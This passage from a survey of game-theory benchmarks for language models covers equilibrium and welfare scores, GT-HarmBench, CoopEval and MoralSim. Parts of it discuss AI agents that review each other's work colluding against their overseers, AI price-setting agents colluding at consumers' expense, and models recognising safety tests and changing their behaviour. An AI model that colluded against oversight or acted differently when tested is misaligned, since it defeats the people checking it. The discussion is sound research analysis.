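| Gemini 2.5 | 71% | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.887 | −0.680 |

No alternative did meaningfully better than the fitted rate, though the constant rate of 2/3 was slightly better for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. The exact equilibrium, which also specifies which numbers to bluff with, did far worse than a coin toss for all five models, scoring between −6 and −10. Its predictions are all-or-nothing, so each wrong one carries a very large penalty.

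Some models bluffed about as often as the equilibrium requires, but with the wrong numbers. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3. Players with lower numbers give up less by bluffing, so a player responding to the payoffs should bluff less often as its number rises.

#### What this means for lambda

For most models, the best-fitting λ in this test was about zero, the value for random choice. But their bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%, and these differences carried over to new games, so the low λ means only that the assumed payoffs did not predict when a model would bluff.

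A high λ was also an unreliable sign of rationality. The first version gave GPT-4o-mini the highest λ in the bluffing game, 0.61, and classed it as close to equilibrium, but it is now the furthest of the five models from the correct rate.

A shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun simulated players with a known λ, their method recovered it accurately from as few as 18 games, and they had at least 100 per model. Quantal response could still fit in other games or with better assumptions about payoffs. The fitted rate doesn't explain why a model bluffs or predict what would happen if the payoffs changed. A stronger test would be to change the penalty for a caught bluff and see which explanation predicts the new rate.

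*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) had already used held-out choices to compare theories of human play. Across ten sets of experiments, Nash equilibrium predicted choices less well than theories that allow for human error and limited reasoning. The best of the established theories combined level-k reasoning with quantal response, but its best-fitting parameters had values that did not make sense under their usual interpretation. A theory can therefore predict choices well even if its parameters do not measure what their names suggest.

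The best-fitting theory also varied between models in the 22-model study by Jia and colleagues. Pechon-Elkins and Chun argue that such differences may reflect simple habits or software faults unless researchers exclude invalid answers and include a fitted rate in the comparison.

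## What equilibrium play implies about safety in theory

A correctly computed equilibrium score does not measure how good the outcome was for the players overall. Equilibrium and non-equilibrium outcomes can each be good or bad. In the table, "good" means that joint welfare is as high as the game allows, and "bad" means as low as the game allows.

| | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
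| **Good** | Both hunt stag in the Stag Hunt | Both cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **Bad** | Both defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma | Both go straight in Chicken |

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and worst in a crash.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
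| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The crash is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 2 instead of 0 by swerving. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The total payoff is higher when both swerve (12 instead of 9), but then either driver could gain 1 by going straight.

In the game of chicken, drivers can crash even when each follows an equilibrium strategy. If each aims for the equilibrium that favours them, both go straight, and a measure that scores each choice separately gives them 100% equilibrium accuracy. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, so they crash one time in nine.

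Players who want exactly the same thing can fail in a similar way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

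Changing the payoffs can also easily make an equilibrium better or worse for the players without changing their equilibrium strategies. A best response depends only on how a player's own actions compare, given what the other player does. If all of Row's payoffs when Column defects change by the same amount, Row should play as before. The table applies such changes to both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

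| Version | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Each player loses 100 if the other defects | 3, 3 | −100, 5 | −99, −99 |
| Each player gains 10 if the other defects | 3, 3 | 10, 5 | 11, 11 |

In all three versions, defecting is the best response to either action, and any given pair of strategies has the same equilibrium accuracy, Nash distance, regret and NashConv. But mutual defection is a disaster in the second version and the best possible outcome in the third.

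### Poor reasoning or different preferences

A player who cooperates in a single Prisoner's Dilemma may have reasoned badly, or may want something other than the most points. An equilibrium score measures both the player's reasoning and its goals, without separating them.

Economists have the same problem with human subjects. *Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) argues that most experiments said to refute equilibrium don't refute it, because the experimenters control the subjects' monetary payoffs but only assume their preferences. Its example is a small ultimatum game. The proposer can offer an even split, which the responder has to accept, or a 90/10 split, which the responder can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Early researchers predicted that the proposer would offer 90/10 and the responder would accept.

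That prediction depends on five assumptions. The responder prefers 10% to nothing and acts on that preference. The proposer knows this, prefers 90% to 50%, and acts accordingly. If proposers offer an even split instead, at least one assumption is false, but we can't tell which from the result alone. A responder who would rather see both players get nothing than accept 10% can be consistent. A proposer who knows this should offer half, and the even split is then the equilibrium of the game they are playing.

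For a language model, the points in the prompt correspond to the money in Weibull's example. A model that cooperates has not maximised its points, which is a mistake only if points were its only objective.

### Payoffs that include concern for others

Concern for the other player is simple to add to the mathematics. Suppose that a player values an outcome at

own payoff + *a* × the other player's payoff

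where *a* is 0 for a purely selfish player and 1 for a player who counts both payoffs equally. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the player compares these values:

| The other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is a best response when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 3*a* | 5 | *a* is at least 2/3 |
| Defects | 5*a* | 1 + *a* | *a* is at least 1/4 |

Once *a* reaches 2/3, cooperating is a best response to anything the other player does. This threshold is the gain from defecting against a cooperator (2) divided by the harm to that cooperator (3). Two players with *a* above 2/3 who always cooperate are in equilibrium by their own values, but their Nash distance is 2, the maximum, when measured by the payoffs in the prompt.

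When *a* is between 1/4 and 2/3, a player's best response is to cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator. At *a* = 1/2, defecting alone is worth 5, mutual cooperation 4.5, cooperating alone 2.5 and mutual defection 1.5, the same order as the payoffs in Chicken. Two moderately generous players could therefore both defect, each expecting the other to cooperate.

The threshold depends on the game's payoffs. If they are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it falls to 1/2. A player with *a* = 0.6 would cooperate with a cooperator in that game but, with the same values, defect in the usual one. In the shared-pot game that Teo used, each token contributed lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6 and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.2, so *a* = 1/2 is enough to justify contributing everything. The steady contributions that Teo attributed to a fixed level of reasoning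 could therefore also reflect some concern for the group.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much concern for others a game requires. They add a multiple of the players' total payoff to each player's own payoff and find the smallest multiple that makes an outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. For the usual Prisoner's Dilemma the multiple is 2, which is equivalent to *a* = 2/3. They prove that this number is unrelated to how much the players lose at equilibrium, so a game with a very bad equilibrium may require only a little concern.

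In some games, even players who care a great deal about the total payoff fall slightly short of the best total. When players can draw any amount from a shared resource, Apt and Schäfer find that no finite weight on the total payoff makes the best total an equilibrium. At the best level of use, taking slightly more hardly changes the total but clearly benefits the taker. Anyone who gives their own payoff even a little extra weight will therefore take too much, though the excess shrinks as their concern for the total grows.

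Concern for others can also lower welfare. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024), selfish players in a large population always defect, while altruists try to raise total welfare. In one example, the presence of altruists lowers welfare by 20%. Altruists can get stuck where total welfare is lowest, because a small change in how many of them cooperate would not affect the total there, so none has a reason to switch.

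This kind of concern can't be detected in two-player zero-sum games. If Row wins *u*, Column loses *u*, so Row values the outcome at *u* − *au*, or (1 − *a*)*u*. For any *a* below 1, this multiplies every payoff by the same positive number and leaves the best responses unchanged. A selfish model and a generous one should therefore play two-player poker the same way, so the card-game tests provide no evidence of which kind was playing.

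### Telling the model to maximise points

Researchers can reply that their prompts specified the model's goal. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos instructed models to maximise their own total payoff, and Lorè and Heydari gave a similar instruction. Under such a prompt, a model that cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has either failed to find the best response or failed to follow the instruction.

The test then measures competence and obedience together. A model that defects has shown that it can adopt and pursue a goal from the prompt, but it might still cooperate if the prompt gave no goal or if the points stood for people's lives. A model that cooperates despite the instruction may look kind in the game, but it could be a poor choice to negotiate on someone's behalf.

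Leaving out the instruction may not solve the problem. In *GT-HarmBench*, adding numerical payoffs to a story was enough to move models towards equilibrium play, so some models may treat the numbers as a hint about what to maximise.

A better approach is to measure preferences separately. Researchers could ask a model to choose between 3 points for each player and 5 points for itself with none for the other, with no one else making a decision. A model that consistently picks the equal split behaves as if *a* is at least 2/3, and researchers could then check whether it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma accordingly. The check would be imperfect because preferences measured outside a game may change inside it. Weibull describes evidence that people's willingness to refuse an unfair offer depends on what else the proposer could have offered.

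A model may also cooperate in self-play because it knows it is facing a copy of itself and reasons that the copy will probably make the same choice. If the probability of a match is *q* whichever action it picks, cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Hammond and colleagues note that this reasoning follows evidential decision theory. It conflicts with the usual definition of a best response, which holds the other player's action fixed. A purely selfish model could cooperate with its copy for this reason, then defect against a different model.

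### Cooperation and collusion in repeated games

Selfish players can also cooperate because they expect to meet again. As explained earlier, with the usual payoffs, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation between them when *d*, the weight of each round relative to the one before, is at least 0.5. Cooperation in an open-ended game is therefore weak evidence of good will.

The same threat can sustain price-fixing. Suppose the players are two petrol stations that can keep prices high (cooperate) or undercut each other (defect). If *d* is at least 0.5, high prices are an equilibrium. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007) use "tacit collusion" to mean sellers' ability to coordinate in this way, at consumers' expense, without an explicit agreement.

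The payoff table leaves out the motorists. When both stations switch from low prices to high ones, their joint profit rises from 2 to 6 a round. Suppose motorists lose 6, of which 4 is extra profit for the stations and 2 is the value of trips they no longer make. Total welfare falls by 2, yet a test that counts only the players' payoffs gives the stations perfect utilitarian accuracy.

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. If *n* sellers share the profit equally, and one who undercuts the rest takes all of it for one round and then earns nothing, collusion can be sustained only if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. That threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

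There is some evidence from real markets that software can learn to collude. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues think the algorithms, which were not language models, had probably adapted to collude.

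The people outside the game could also be the AI systems' overseers. Suppose a company has two AI agents review each other's work, and each earns credit both for passing review and for reporting the other's faults. If they expect to keep meeting, they may both do better by approving everything. Hammond and colleagues warn that many proposed safety methods, including ones in which AI systems oversee or attack one another, depend on the systems not cooperating. They found very few studies of how well such methods withstand collusion.

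Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, acknowledge this danger and give everyday examples, such as students who share answers in an exam. They also point out that skills used for cooperation can serve coercion. Understanding someone helps in finding a fair deal but also in finding their weaknesses, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats.

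They nevertheless propose that broad improvements in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm, arguing that gains from cooperation add up, while improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them. This is less reassuring when skill is unevenly spread. For example, a motorist who buys petrol from two stations with equally skilled pricing agents has no comparable skill to offset the agents' advantage.

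### The case for equilibrium measures

Equilibrium measures are still relevant to safety, and the best argument for them starts with resistance to exploitation. Suppose an AI monitor can inspect only one of two activity logs each hour, and an attacker has to leave traces in one of them. This is a version of matching pennies. A monitor that chooses by tossing a fair coin catches the attacker half the time, whatever the attacker does, while a monitor with a predictable habit may never catch an attacker who has noticed it. Low exploitability is therefore a safety property in such a setting. Hammond and colleagues expect people to have strong incentives to deploy agents that learn another agent's weaknesses through repeated contact.

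This argument is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium strategies guarantee a minimum payoff. Dafoe and colleagues argue that such pure conflict is rare, both among possible games and in real life. They also found that in machine learning papers on multi-agent topics, around 10 to 15% of citations in that area were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Outside zero-sum games, avoiding exploitation can mean giving up a lot. A player who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma never gets less than 1, but loses any chance of lasting cooperation.

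#### Stability and changes to the rules

A good outcome that is also an equilibrium doesn't depend on the players being generous. If two models cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma only because of their preferences, a selfish newcomer can take advantage of them. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's tests, larger models that cooperated with each other stopped doing so against Llama-3-8B.

Designers can sometimes change the rules so that the good outcome becomes stable:

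- With a fine of more than 2 points for defecting, cooperation is the best response to either action, because defecting against a cooperator now earns less than 3.
- Dafoe and colleagues describe a commitment by one player to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then has a choice between 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.
- In Chicken, a mediator can pick at random from three plans, in which both drivers swerve or one of them does, and tell each driver only their own part. A driver told to swerve expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from going straight. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve. Both therefore do best by obeying. They never crash and average 5 each, compared with about 4.7 in the mixed equilibrium.

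Such rules work on players who respond to payoffs. A model that cooperates out of habit might do well without a fine, but it might also keep fixing prices after a regulator penalizes it. Testing whether a model best-responds when payoffs change can therefore help designers judge whether a rule will work on it.

An equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for the players, as when two players always defect and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The definition of equilibrium also considers only one player changing strategy at a time, so it doesn't rule out a change that two or more players make together.

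#### Prediction and early warning

If a model reliably best-responds, developers can predict how it will react to a new reward or penalty, provided they know the payoffs it is pursuing and what it expects others to do. A benchmark score on games with a printed payoff table does not give them all of this information. Even with it, they may be unable to predict a single outcome in a game with several equilibria, such as an open-ended repeated game.

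Scores may be more useful as a warning of new abilities. Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures between agents with the same goal to become less common as AI systems improve, but they think greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse. The sharp fall in OpenAI models' poker losses, for example, is evidence that the models became much better at handling hidden information and an opponent with opposing interests. A model with that ability may be better able to work out when a bluff or a threat would pay off, though its score is not evidence that it would bluff or threaten the people it works for.

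A low score is less informative. The model may have misinterpreted the wording or given weight to the other player's payoff. It may also do much better with help, as the small Qwen model did at poker once it could use a solver.

Even a reliable, near-perfect score does not measure the model's goals. In the example of the two logs, an attacker who tosses a fair coin to decide where to hide gets the same perfect score as the monitor. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the study of cooperation, which takes agents' preferences as given, from making an AI system want what its user intends. Equilibrium measures likewise take payoffs as given. Hammond and colleagues add that agents can each serve their own users faithfully and still produce disastrous results together, as two careful drivers might if they followed different rules of the road.

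## High-stakes dilemmas scored for equilibrium and for joint welfare

In most of the tests described so far, players earned points that represented nothing outside the game. Pepijn Cobben, Xuanqiang Angelo Huang and colleagues instead built *GT-HarmBench* from stories about arms races, data breaches and drug trials. They scored each outcome against both the game's equilibria and the highest joint welfare.

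### From a list of risks to 1,535 stories

The stories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 ways in which AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 read each entry and kept the 604 that involved several parties whose decisions affect one another. It then matched each of these to one or more of six games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes, Coordination and No Conflict. In Coordination, the players only need to choose the same option. In No Conflict, one action is best for everyone, so it tests whether models understand the task. Entries fitted three games on average.

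For each pairing of a risk with a game, GPT-5.1 wrote two versions of a story, one from each player's point of view, without game-theory terms. It also wrote a payoff table, which the tested models did not see in the main test. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must choose between accepting limits on autonomous strike drones and speeding up their deployment. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival holds back, and the worst is to hold back alone. If both accelerate, both are worse off than if both had accepted limits. The tested model must recommend an action.

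GPT-5.1 then graded each story for realism and for how well it fitted the intended game. The researchers kept the stories that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both, which left 1,535 of 1,816. Nearly all the Prisoner's Dilemmas passed, but only 65% of the Stag Hunts did.

One model therefore selected the risks, wrote the stories and graded them, and it was also one of the models tested. When grading, it may well miss the kinds of mistake it makes when writing. In a small human check, two members of the research team read 30 stories, named the game in each, and gave the same answer for 26. This shows that they read the stories alike, but not necessarily as intended. Results from other companies' models are more reassuring, since Gemini 3 Flash identified the intended game 97% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 91%. A program also confirmed that 1,530 of the payoff tables have the right structure,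 but it did not check the stories.

The same risk often appears as several different games, so the results can't show how often a real arms race would be a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt.

### Two scores for one pair of choices

Each model answered both versions of a story separately, and its two answers pick out one cell of the payoff table. That cell is correct for equilibrium accuracy if it is a pure-strategy equilibrium, and correct for utilitarian accuracy if it has the highest total payoff. An answer the software cannot read counts as wrong on both measures.

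Mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff in all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. In Chicken, which outcome has the highest total depends on the payoffs that GPT-5.1 chose. Both players swerving has the highest total in 61% of the Chicken tables, ties with one player going straight in 33%, and has a lower total in 6%.

The researchers tested how much the exact payoff values matter by redrawing them 1,000 times, keeping their order and the models' choices the same. Utilitarian accuracy fell by 8 points on average, entirely because of the Chicken games. No model moved more than two places in the ranking, so the ranking is more dependable than the accuracy percentages.

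### Results for 15 models

On average, the models reached the highest joint welfare in 61% of scenarios. The table gives utilitarian accuracy, except in the column marked equilibrium accuracy. The overall figure also includes No Conflict, where nearly every model scored 100%.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma, equilibrium | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Coordination | Overall |
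|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 1% | 92% | 68% | 70% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 6% | 87% | 44% | 84% | 78% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 9% | 90% | 66% | 72% | 92% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 5% | 88% | 45% | 72% | 66% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 4% | 71% | 37% | 79% | 73% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 14% | 89% | 48% | 39% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 27% | 89% | 54% | 55% | 84% | 64% |
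| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 21% | 91% | 40% | 31% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 53% | 91% | 57% | 85% | 89% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 20% | 66% | 23% | 64% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 40% | 36% | 40% | 85% | 67% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 76% | 79% | 57% | 31% | 92% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 65% | 87% | 50% | 26% | 85% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 91% | 54% | 50% | 20% | 88% | 35% |
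| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 51% | 44% | 28% | 38% | 50% | 33% |
| Average | 47% | 32% | 77% | 47% | 57% | 80% | 61% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two copies of a model both cooperated 47% of the time and both defected 32% of the time. In the other 21%, the model cooperated in one version of the story and defected in the other, or gave an unreadable answer. Unreadable answers affect Qwen3 30B most, whose overall score rises from 33% to 43% when they are excluded.

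Models can also reach equilibrium often but score low on welfare in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 reached an equilibrium in 73% of the Stag Hunts, but both copies hunted the stag in only 31% of them. In another 42%, both chose the hare, the equilibrium with lower joint welfare.

A model can score high on utilitarian accuracy without understanding the strategic situation. The small Llama 3.2 3B scored 72%, ahead of GPT-5.2's 63%. But when asked to name the game, Llama was right only 11% of the time, worse than random guessing among six games, while GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time. A model could do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma just by choosing whatever sounds responsible. The cooperative options in the paper's examples include reporting a data breach and explaining a drug's risks to patients.

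The overall 61% also depends on the mix of games. Almost a third of the scenarios are Prisoner's Dilemmas, and giving the six games equal weight would raise the average to 68%. Models can also fail without acting selfishly. In Battle of the Sexes, two parties who both want a common standard fail if they pick different ones. In Coordination, models often matched by choosing the first option listed, and shuffling the options cut their success by an average of 10.5 points.

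Chance explains little of the difference between models. The researchers reran 13 of them five times on 278 scenarios, and a model's average typically varied by less than 2 points. They could not rerun Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Pro because their providers had withdrawn them, so the lowest score in the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from a single run.

#### When the other player is a different model

Self-play favours cooperative models, because a cooperator always meets another cooperator. The prompts never identify the opponent as a particular model, so the researchers could estimate cross-play by combining one model's answer in the first role with another's in the second. When only readable answers were counted, utilitarian accuracy averaged 63% in self-play and 57% in cross-play. Claude 4.5 Opus fell the most, from 88% to 67%, while Grok 4.1 Fast gained 4 points.

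The score does not show which player does worse. Opus cooperated in at least 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas in either role, and Grok defected in at least 91%. If the two were paired, whoever took Opus's advice would get the worst possible payoff in at least 89% of the scenarios. Opus might stop cooperating if the game were repeated, but combining the models' separate answers cannot show whether it would.

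### Adding numbers and removing the story

The researchers next added the numerical payoffs to the stories. On average across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, equilibrium accuracy rose by 7.7 points and utilitarian accuracy fell by 10.6. Utilitarian accuracy fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, but hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

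When the researchers removed the stories and showed the models only payoff tables with actions called A and B, equilibrium accuracy in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached 0.91. Claude 4.5 Opus, the most cooperative model in the stories, went from 98% mutual cooperation to none. Of the 14 models tested this way, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still showed any mutual cooperation.

This has at least two possible explanations. A bare table may prompt the textbook answer because it looks like a textbook problem. Or the models' choices may reflect concern for the people in the stories, such as patients and civilians, whom the table leaves out. A better test would use stories in which cooperation between the players harms bystanders. Concern for the bystanders should then reduce cooperation, but a model that responds only to the players' payoffs should cooperate as often as before.

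The models' written reasoning is of limited help here. In 12,255 replies from four models, appeals to total welfare were 21 percentage points more common when the outcome was best for both players, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points less common. But Opus cooperated and wrote about welfare more than the other models did, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between models.

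#### The same result in other games and newer models

A separate benchmark gives similar results for games without high-stakes stories. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used four dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- A three-player public goods game, in which contributions to a shared pot grow by half and are then split equally.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
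- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5 and the cheaper one takes a bonus from the other. Undercutting step by step leads both to $2.

They told six models to maximise their own points, gave the actions neutral labels, and let the models answer with probabilities, from which the software drew an action. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had often cooperated in the *GT-HarmBench* stories. Gemini 3 Flash defected with reasoning on or off, so defection does not depend on written reasoning.

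Most of the models in both benchmarks date from late 2025. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All but GPT-4o again defected essentially every time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. These results update the finding for bare games, but not the scores for the stories.

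Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of them switched between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

The models mostly justified cooperating as being in their own interest, using much the same reasoning about copies as in the previous section. Kundu and colleagues base a definition of equilibrium on this reasoning. When one of two cooperating players considers defecting, the definition assumes that the other would also defect with probability *b* and otherwise keep cooperating. With the usual payoffs, defecting earns 5 − 4*b* on average and cooperating earns 3, so mutual cooperation is stable once *b* reaches one half. At *b* = 0, the definition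 is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

This kind of cooperation can be fragile, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Similarity probably explains little of the cooperation in *GT-HarmBench*, whose stories describe the other player as a rival company or government rather than a copy of the model.

### Interventions that change play

Cobben, Huang and colleagues also tested five interventions on six models by adding a sentence or two to each story. In these additions, the other party sends a message, signs a contract or offers a payment, both parties face penalties, or a mediator gives advice. Without them, the models averaged 62% utilitarian accuracy. Adding a mediator raised the average by 31 percentage points, and adding a contract raised it by 3.

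The size of the mediator's effect is less surprising given the wording. In the prompt, a mediator described as respected and independent recommends an action, which is nearly always the one scored as correct. The experiment therefore measures how readily models take good advice. Adding a second mediator who recommended defecting would make it more informative, since a model that followed both would be showing deference rather than concern for joint welfare.

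In Chicken, contracts raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Each copy of the model read that the other party would swerve, so its best response was to go straight, and when both did so they crashed. With messages, this could easily happen in real life: two drivers promise to swerve, and each takes advantage of the other's promise. The contract result is harder to apply because each copy was told that the *other* party was legally bound to swerve, but not that it was bound itself. Two drivers who had signed such contracts would know about their own penalties.

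Payments reduced equilibrium accuracy by 5 points, and penalties reduced it by 2. The researchers interpret these drops as cooperative departures from equilibrium. But a large enough payment or fine changes the equilibrium, as the previous section showed. The prompts give no amounts, and the score still uses the original payoffs, so a model that cooperates to avoid a penalty may be best-responding to the game it was given.

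#### Changing the rules of the game

Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules of the game. They left out messages, advance commitment by one player and a mediator's recommendations, because defecting remains a selfish player's best action under all three. The mediator that worked so well in *GT-HarmBench* only makes recommendations, so a purely selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would ignore it.

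In *CoopEval*, players can instead hand their decision to the mediator. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, delegating is the best response to a partner who delegates, because it earns 2 while refusing earns at most 1.

A contract can do the same through payments. If both players agree that whoever defects pays 2 to the other, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of the 1 from mutual defection. So cooperation is better whatever the other player does.

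The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which to use. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The table gives average payoffs over all four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common.

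| Rule | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no change | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record and that of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | not applicable |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | not applicable |
| Same partner each round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator who acts for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

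The results after selection are the most encouraging. With a mediator, a contract or a lasting partner, selection drove out the models that handled the rules badly, so cooperation did not depend on generosity. Without any of these rule changes, selection removed what little cooperation there was. But the simulation reuses the results of earlier matches, so it can't show what would happen if the models learned new ways to exploit the rules. Each combination of models also played only three times.

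Reputation worked poorly because models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, which removes much of the reason to build a good reputation. Contracts had a drawback too, since their payments can make the gains uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 (with a wide margin of error).

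### Harm to people outside the game

Like the motorists in the previous section's petrol station example, the voters, bank customers and patients in the *GT-HarmBench* stories do not count towards utilitarian accuracy. The score still favours the better outcome in the printed Prisoner's Dilemma examples, where cooperation is good for these people too, but it does not always do so.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) describes two companies that can train language models on data that respects users' privacy or violates it. If both respect privacy, they split the market evenly. If one violates it, that company wins 75% of the users. If both violate it, the scandal shrinks the market to 60 users. If 100 users are available in a normal month, the companies' joint profit is 100 whether both respect privacy or only one does, so utilitarian accuracy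 would count both outcomes as perfect.

Their benchmark, MoralSim, scores a model's actions directly. The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperates or, in a public goods game, the average share of its money it contributes. Nine models from 2025 and earlier played repeated games in a neutral version and in three moral settings: reporting earnings honestly to a business partner, protecting privacy, and making a cleaning product without harming the environment. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal. In the main runs, the opponent always cooperated or always defected.

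Every model behaved more morally in the moral settings than in the neutral one. GPT-4o's score rose from 20% to 68%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 1% to 15%. The moral scores ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and no model was consistently moral. Scores fell when a low payoff could end the game early, and they were lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game.

Most models did best at honest reporting, where cheating hurts a partner, and worst at privacy, where cheating hurts the public. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players may explain this, since they are competitors in the privacy story. If so, a model may give less weight to outsiders than to the other player, and a two-player welfare score would not show this.

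The morality score also has a weakness, because it counts retaliation as immoral. A player who starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move would score only a little above 50%, because half of the opponents always defect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56% and matched its opponent's previous move 76% of the time, so some of its "immoral" choices were probably responses to defection.

### Whether models notice the test

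A model that recognises a safety test might make different choices than it would in real use. *GT-HarmBench* used Claude Sonnet 5 to check 2,666 samples of reasoning from ten models for signs that a model had noticed the test and changed its behaviour. It flagged nine samples (0.34%), seven of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For half of the models, it had only a summary of the reasoning.

That low rate is weak evidence that the models took the stories as real, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models, when asked, can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance.

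It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested affects models' behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which stated awareness had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. In another experiment, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. In a third, models trained on documents that described how safety tests work scored as safer but never mentioned being tested, so a search of their written reasoning would miss the effect.

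In these games, evaluation awareness could lead a model to recommend limits on drones if it treats the prompt as a safety test, or to defect if it treats the prompt as a game-theory exam.

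## Simulated markets and crises, and agents in real use

In a payoff table, the researcher specifies the players, their possible actions and the value of every outcome. A company that lets a language model set its prices specifies very little of this. There may be no written payoffs, the model can do things that no one listed, and its opponents may remember what it did last week. The model usually acts for a client, and some of its opponents may be copies of it. Researchers have studied these conditions in simulated markets and crises, and one AI developer has done so with real goods and money.

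### Pricing agents

A simulated market can still have an equilibrium that researchers can compute. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which they revised in August 2026, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Customers bought according to a formula:

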